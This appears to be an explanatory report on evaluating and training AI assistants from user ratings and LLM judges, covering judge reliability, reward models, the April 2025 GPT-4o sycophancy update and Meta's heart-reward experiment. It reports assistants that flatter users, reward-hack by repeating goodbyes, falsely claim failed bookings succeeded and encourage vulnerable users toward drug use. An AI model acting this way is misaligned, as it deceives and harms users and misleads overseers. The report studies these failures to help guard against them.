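Changing what the judge was asked and shown did help. For the last row of the table, the judge saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions, and its rubric prioritized following company rules and solving the task. The researchers tried both rubrics on about 3,700 conversations by 25 agents. Overall, 40% of the conversations had failed. Among those that scored well, the failure rate was 20% with the rubric about rules and solving the task, and 33% with the one about how the conversation felt. The rubrics differed in both the question and the evidence, so it is unclear which mattered more.

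Satisfaction scores were more useful for comparing whole agents than for judging single conversations. When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 percentage points, the shopper-style score ranked the worse one higher in about 10% of pairs, and the other rubric did so in about 1%. When the success rates were closer, both were wrong about 30% of the time. Developers often have to choose between versions with such small differences.

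The study is strong evidence that a failed task can look fine in a transcript, but it does not show how real customers would have rated these agents. The annotators had no order to change and no money at stake, and the customers in the transcripts were language models. The annotators also could not see the results, and the instructions steered them away from considering results by asking them to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics".

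### Predicting thumbs at Amazon

Another approach is to have a model score specific qualities of an answer and then learn how those scores relate to users' votes. Zhao, Patterson and colleagues tried this in *From Metrics to Meaning* with a chatbot at Amazon, where users rated roughly 3% of answers.

A language model scored each answer or its sources on six qualities, such as whether the answer kept to its sources and covered the whole question. The researchers used the answers that had votes to train a statistical model that predicts a vote from the six scores. They then predicted votes for a much larger set of answers and compared the results before and after an update. By contrast, the method Chen and colleagues used for OpenHands combines predictions with real ratings.

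| Questions | Effect estimated from real votes | Effect estimated from predicted votes |
|---|---|---|
| One topic that the update targeted | −0.362 (200 answers) | −0.029 (1,264 answers) |
| Sample of all topics | +0.164 (134 answers) | −0.059 (3,302 answers) |

Both methods suggest that the update made users less satisfied on the targeted topic, but their results conflict for the chatbot as a whole. Zhao and colleagues trust the predictions more because people with strong opinions may be more likely to vote. That may be so, but the prediction model was trained on those same people's votes. If users who don't vote care about different things, the model will predict their satisfaction wrongly, however many answers it covers.

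The method also assumes that the update could affect votes only through the six scores. None of them covers tone, so the method would miss the effect of a friendlier manner. It further assumes that the two versions faced comparable users and questions, but it compared February with March, and the number of questions rose from 1,413 to 6,616 between those months. Zhao and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable but do not test them.

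### Which uses the scores can support

An LLM judge can score a transcript for a few cents, according to Bodhwani and colleagues, so a developer can score every conversation and test many versions of an assistant that no user has seen. Zhao and colleagues ran such a test by generating new answers to old questions, and predicted a small improvement. A judge also applies the same rubric to every conversation, however many it scores.

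Satisfaction scores from a language model can change from one run to the next. In GAUGE, five runs of the same GPT judge ranked the agents with an average correlation of 0.74 between runs, and only 0.52 for the least similar pair. Compared with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 also favoured Claude agents by 0.75 points out of 7. Developers can reduce these problems by running a judge several times and adding a judge from another company. But combining four judges in GAUGE did not improve decisions between closely matched agents, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

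The evidence a developer needs depends on what the scores are for:

| Use | Check needed |
|---|---|
| Finding conversations for staff to read | Ask a random sample of users for ratings, then count how many dissatisfied ones the judge finds and how many of its warnings are false |
| Choosing between two versions | Test whether the judge and real users prefer the same version, including when the two are close in quality |
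| Following satisfaction over time | Keep the judge and rubric fixed, and see whether scores rise and fall with regular user surveys |
| Reporting the share of satisfied users | Compare the average and spread of the scores with users' own ratings, separately for each large group of users |
| Predicting what one person will like | Compare predictions with new ratings from that person |
| Deciding whether tasks succeeded | Check the order, booking or code itself |

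Labels from outside readers are enough only when the developer wants to know how such readers would judge a reply, such as whether it sounds rude. Even then, the sample should include difficult cases. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), a judge choosing between two options scored 0.93 for agreement when all five human annotators had given the same label, but about 0.76 when only two of the five had chosen the winning label. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the examples, so a developer who tested the judge on those alone would overestimate its agreement with human annotators.

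## Using ratings to train models

When developers train an assistant on ratings, one user's thumbs-up for a flattering answer can affect the answers that everyone else gets.

### From a judgement to a reward

Developers collect judgements and filter out the ones they don't want. They then fit a model that predicts the judgements, and train the assistant to produce answers that the model predicts will be judged better. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with its chatbot, Meta AI. Users can press and hold an answer and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. They do so for about one message in a thousand.

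The researchers collected a million answers with the conversations that led to them, sampled so that 10% of the answers had hearts. They labelled the rest as negative, although a missing heart may only mean that the user never reacts to anything. They tried to filter out examples that were misleading about safety, because users rarely give hearts to refusals, even proper ones. The filtering barely helped, so they kept the data and relied on a separate safety reward.

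The next step is to fit a reward model, a program that reads a conversation and an answer and predicts how people would judge the answer. For choices between two answers, the standard method is the Bradley–Terry formula:

**P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))**

Here r is the reward the model assigns to an answer, and exp is the exponential function. If both answers have the same reward, the formula predicts that people will choose A half the time. If A's reward is 1 point higher, the prediction is 73%. Fitting the model means adjusting the rewards to make people's actual choices as likely as possible.

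A thumbs rating concerns a single answer, so developers can use a logistic model with one score, s:

**P(thumbs up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))**

A score of 0 means a predicted 50% chance of a thumbs-up, and a score of 2 means an 88% chance. Thumbs ratings are harder to learn from than choices between answers, because each rating comes from a different conversation. A thumbs-up may reflect an easy question, a cheerful user or an earlier answer.

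Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired choices, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on pairs. But the labels came from people who had compared two answers to the same request, so the test does not show how well voluntary votes would work.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually limit how far the assistant can move from its starting version. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as:

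**Maximise: average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model**

The distance (KL divergence) measures how differently the two models spread their probability over possible answers. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger β (beta) means stronger optimisation.

Training on ratings can amplify a slight preference among raters. Suppose that in 55% of comparisons, raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief to one that corrects it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, agreement then scores 0.2 points higher. If the starting model agrees with such beliefs 30% of the time, training with β = 5 raises this to 54%, and β = 10 raises it to 76%.

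Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to do this.

### Paid raters and ordinary users

Many developers pay people to judge answers by written guidelines. They can tell these raters to check facts, accept a justified refusal or ignore a friendly tone, and they can assign them questions that few users ask. But the raters have to guess what the person asking wanted. Han and colleagues argue that the raters' judgements reflect researchers' priorities, which may differ from those of users.

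Users know what they wanted, but they choose when to rate an answer and judge it by their own standards. A user may give a thumbs-down because the answer was wrong or slow, or because the assistant refused to help with something dangerous.

How much people prefer answers that agree with them also depends on who they are and what researchers ask them to do. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how much answers agreed with users in three datasets of people's choices between answers. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more, or less, than the alternative did. In the remaining cases, the two agreed equally.

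| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers, acting as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site for comparing models | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a study of diverse values | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

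An assistant should agree with a user who is right, so the researchers also looked at cases where the user was wrong. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The three collections contain different questions and answers, so the comparison doesn't establish that payment or guidelines caused the difference. Still, developers can't assume that all human feedback favours flattery equally.

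### When two rewards disagree

Developers usually add several weighted rewards. Suppose the main reward measures accuracy and helpfulness, and a second predicts thumbs-up votes. A user shows the assistant a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on the second, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

If the main reward has a weight of 1, the totals are:

| Weight on thumbs | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
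|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.825 |
| 0.50 | 1.050 | 1.050 |
| 0.75 | 1.175 | 1.275 |

The flattering answer scores 0.2 points lower on the main reward and 0.4 points higher on thumbs ratings. It has the higher combined reward when the weight on thumbs ratings is more than half the weight on the main reward.

A developer can make training favor the flattering answer without changing the thumbs reward. With weights of 1 on the main reward and 0.4 on the thumbs reward, the candid answer scores higher, 1.00 to 0.96. If another change to the training reduces the main weight to 0.7, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.76.

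### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar may have happened with the update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. OpenAI says it trains its models with a mixture of rewards, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a reward based on thumbs votes. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

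The update also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward, which until then had kept sycophancy under control. It thought the votes had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company did not publish the weights, so outsiders can't work out how much each change contributed.

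OpenAI's usual tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and so did the A/B test, a trial with a small number of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that these users were also more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to keep conversations going. But OpenAI's launch process did not include a test for sycophancy, so nobody had a figure to weigh against the good ratings.

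OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Complaints came quickly. When one user asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the update had gone wrong. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

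Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis than OpenAI's, that the company had given too much weight to conversations users liked. They also report that the March version, which OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too. The reward added in April can't explain the March version's sycophancy, although OpenAI may have used thumbs ratings in other ways before then. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* describes these ratings as a normal part of how the company shapes its models.

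In the same statement, OpenAI promised to change how it collects and uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, reports that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. It does not describe the new measure or its weight in training, but it says OpenAI looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Tracking return visits would not have revealed the April problem, since the sycophantic version did well on that measure too.

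### Training on hearts at Meta

Meta's experiment shows more clearly what a single reward can do, because Han and colleagues varied only that reward's weight. They trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, all with a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. They then randomly assigned Meta AI users to the versions and collected responses to at least a million prompts per version.

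| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Training on user feedback therefore made that feedback more positive, and Han and colleagues considered the moderate version a healthy balance. The absolute gains were small. Users of the baseline gave about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages, and users of the aggressive version gave about 128. The confidence interval for the moderate version's increase ran from less than 1% to about 19%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treated every prompt as independent even though one user can give many hearts.

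The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so training with it could do little to make the assistant more accurate.

Training on hearts also taught the assistant to say goodbye. In the training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to have a heart, because people often use a heart to close a pleasant conversation. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye even when there had been no such conversation. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye again and again. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

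### Learning which users are easily swayed

An assistant may also learn to treat users differently according to what they reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with other language models playing the users and supplying the feedback. The assistant was initially Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the researchers trained the assistant on its best- and worst-rated conversations, then collected new ones.

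In one setting, users asked the assistant to book tickets, but the booking tool failed. The users could not see the error and gave bad ratings if the assistant admitted it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, which would please users only until they found out that it hadn't.

In another setting, users talked to the assistant as they might to a therapist. Some wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and gave good ratings if the assistant encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users did this, the assistant learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified these users from background information in the conversation, which in the main experiment suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It could also learn to identify them from other cues.

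Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of conversations are harmful, someone who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of finding no harmful ones. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are somewhat harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

The researchers found similar effects in larger models from another family, Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters. They designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the study shows what training can do when such users exist, but not how many there are. Real people have weaknesses of this kind too. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic advice more highly.

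### Learning from what users write next

Developers can often learn what to change from a user's follow-up message, but not from a thumbs-down. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* examined over a million conversations with ChatGPT and found that users retried a request with some feedback or clarification in about 27% of their messages. The researchers, most of them at Meta, had a small Llama model use these messages to rewrite the unsatisfactory answers, then trained the same model to prefer the rewrites.

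On requests from 100 users, a judge model chose the original Llama's answers over ChatGPT's 32.5% of the time. After training, Llama's share rose to 52.0%. It reached 46.3% in a comparison run that trained it on answers rewritten without the users' feedback. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on new answers, and the feedback added about 6 points. Ten people compared the trained model's answers with the original's and preferred the trained model's 72.6% of the time.

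The result depended heavily on using reward models to filter out poor requests and rewrites. Without this step, the overall gain was only 2.5 points, so the users' feedback worked well only when combined with rewards from another source.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use follow-up messages without a reward model. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. The researchers show the complaint to the model and calculate how likely it would now be to write each token (a word or part of a word) of its original answer:

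**Token's learning signal = log(probability after seeing the complaint / probability before)**

If a complaint lowers the probability of an unnecessary word from 0.5 to 0.05, the signal is log(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely. The signal is 0 if the complaint doesn't change the probability.

They tried this with about 14,000 conversations and four small models. All four improved by 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers. The models also got slightly better at following precise instructions. One model's score on hard maths and coding questions fell from 9.0 to 7.8, but the other three stayed level or improved.

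The method assumes that the user's next message improves the model's judgement, which may not be true when the user is mistaken. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), simulated users challenged correct answers to maths and medical questions. OLMo 3, one of the model families that Kleine Buening and colleagues trained, switched to a wrong answer in over 60% of cases. Training on such exchanges could teach a model to give the wrong answer before anyone objects. The main benchmarks in the follow-up study covered instruction following, writing, coding and knowledge, but not whether models abandon correct answers when challenged.

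Liu and colleagues got mixed results with a simpler method, which trained the model on whether each follow-up was praise or criticism. It improved the small model Mistral-7B on most tests but made another small model, Vicuna-7B, worse on WildBench, a set of long, complex questions. The researchers also had a stronger model rewrite criticised answers. When they used the content of the criticism, Vicuna did better on short questions, but both models scored lower on WildBench.

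Some users praised the assistant for getting around its own safety rules, hoping that it would continue, so a model trained on all praise would also learn from theirs.

Users' behaviour while reading answers may also help train models. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* recorded the mouse and eye movements of 59 paid online workers as they read answers to 1,336 questions. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. It also nearly tripled the relative improvement in eight language models trained using the reward model's judgements.

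### Why a good rating can fail in training

Before Meta trained anything on hearts, its reward model was very useful for comparing assistants. Across ten model versions, the predicted scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the number of hearts users gave. Hearts and helpfulness also tended to go together. When Meta trained the assistant to earn hearts, it earned more of them, as predicted, but it became less helpful, and the link between hearts and helpfulness weakened.

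Training favors answers with unusually high rewards, including answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose 5% of an assistant's answers contain a kind of flattery that the reward model scores above everything else. This makes little difference when comparing two assistants that flatter users equally often. But if training selects the highest-scoring of four answers each time, as Meta's did, 19% of the selected answers will be flattering. If it selects from 16 answers, 56% will be.

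Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training increases sycophancy when answers that agree with false beliefs are over-represented among those with the highest rewards. Average rewards may not reveal the problem, because most sycophantic answers could score badly while a few score extremely well, and strong optimisation will favour those few. The effect is small if the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs, because training then has little to amplify.

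Some evidence suggests that ratings are not the main source of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three sycophancy benchmarks. Before the models were trained on preferences between answers, their scores were already at least 92% as high as they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. OLMo 3's tendency to echo users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% after preference training, in a stage that rewarded answers a computer could check.

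This is consistent with the mathematics, because optimisation amplifies habits the model already has, and those habits can come from the texts and example answers used earlier in training. The results suggest that removing a live reward based on users' votes would not completely remove sycophancy. They do not show what such a reward would do, because the three models learned from fixed preference datasets.

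### Delayed ratings

One remedy is to ask users later, when they know more. The traveller with the Sunday ferry would give a more useful rating after the weekend. But fewer people would respond, and it would be harder to connect a rating with the answer that caused it. Han and colleagues found that long-term signals, such as whether people keep using the product, can be much harder to predict than heart reactions.

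Users never discover some mistakes. Sharma and colleagues found that users who had apparently acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations with Claude highly. Training for approval over a longer period might even reward more patient manipulation. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten turns of conversation, but the training was too unstable to show whether this happens. Their main experiments and Meta's both used feedback given during the conversation, so the case for delayed ratings still rests mostly on reasoning rather than experiments.

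### Limits and penalties

Capping the weight on user votes is easy and seems to help. At Meta, the model trained with a weight of 0.1 lost much less helpfulness than the one trained with 0.3, and it did not start repeating goodbyes. But no cap is safe for every answer. In the business plan example, the flattering answer gets the higher total reward when the weight is above 0.5. If that answer scored 0.78 on the main reward instead of 0.6, any weight above 0.05 would be enough.

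Han and colleagues suggested counting hearts only when an answer scores well on helpfulness. If the main reward had to be at least 0.7, the original flattering answer would get no credit for its predicted thumbs. The researchers had not tested this rule, and it would fail whenever the main reward overrated a flattering answer.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level. This targets sycophancy more directly, but the developer needs to know when the user is wrong, because a penalty on all agreement would teach the assistant to argue with users who are right.

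Developers can also remove harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues used another language model to do this, which often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, however, the assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and started talking users out of booking, for example by casting doubt on the weather at their destination. The filter was worse at identifying this as harmful.

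### Tests that training has not touched

OpenAI responded to the April failure by adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. These tests would probably have caught the April change, which users noticed within days, but they can miss narrower changes. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity on their manipulative models, the scores were often no worse than before training. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Developers therefore also need to test models on conversations like those in the training data, including ones with vulnerable users.

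Developers should also test with memory and personal details switched on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Their test labels whether each user's claim is valid, so an assistant does not lose points for agreeing with a correct one.

Another safeguard is to keep some measures out of training. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the April update and to judge it, so a model that had learned to win votes was likely to do well. Flattery could also raise its other user measures, preferences and return visits. A better check would have different weaknesses from these measures, such as confirming that a booking exists or having an expert look for mistakes in the answer. The testers who thought the update felt off provided a check of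 this kind, and OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on such evidence even when A/B tests look good.

A measure that is never used in training can still stop being an independent check if developers use it to choose between versions of a model. OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the April update, narrowed them down with tests and compared the remaining ones on real users. Choosing the best-rated version favours flattery in the same way as choosing the best-rated answer. A developer who wants an independent final check needs a measure that is applied only after the version has been chosen.
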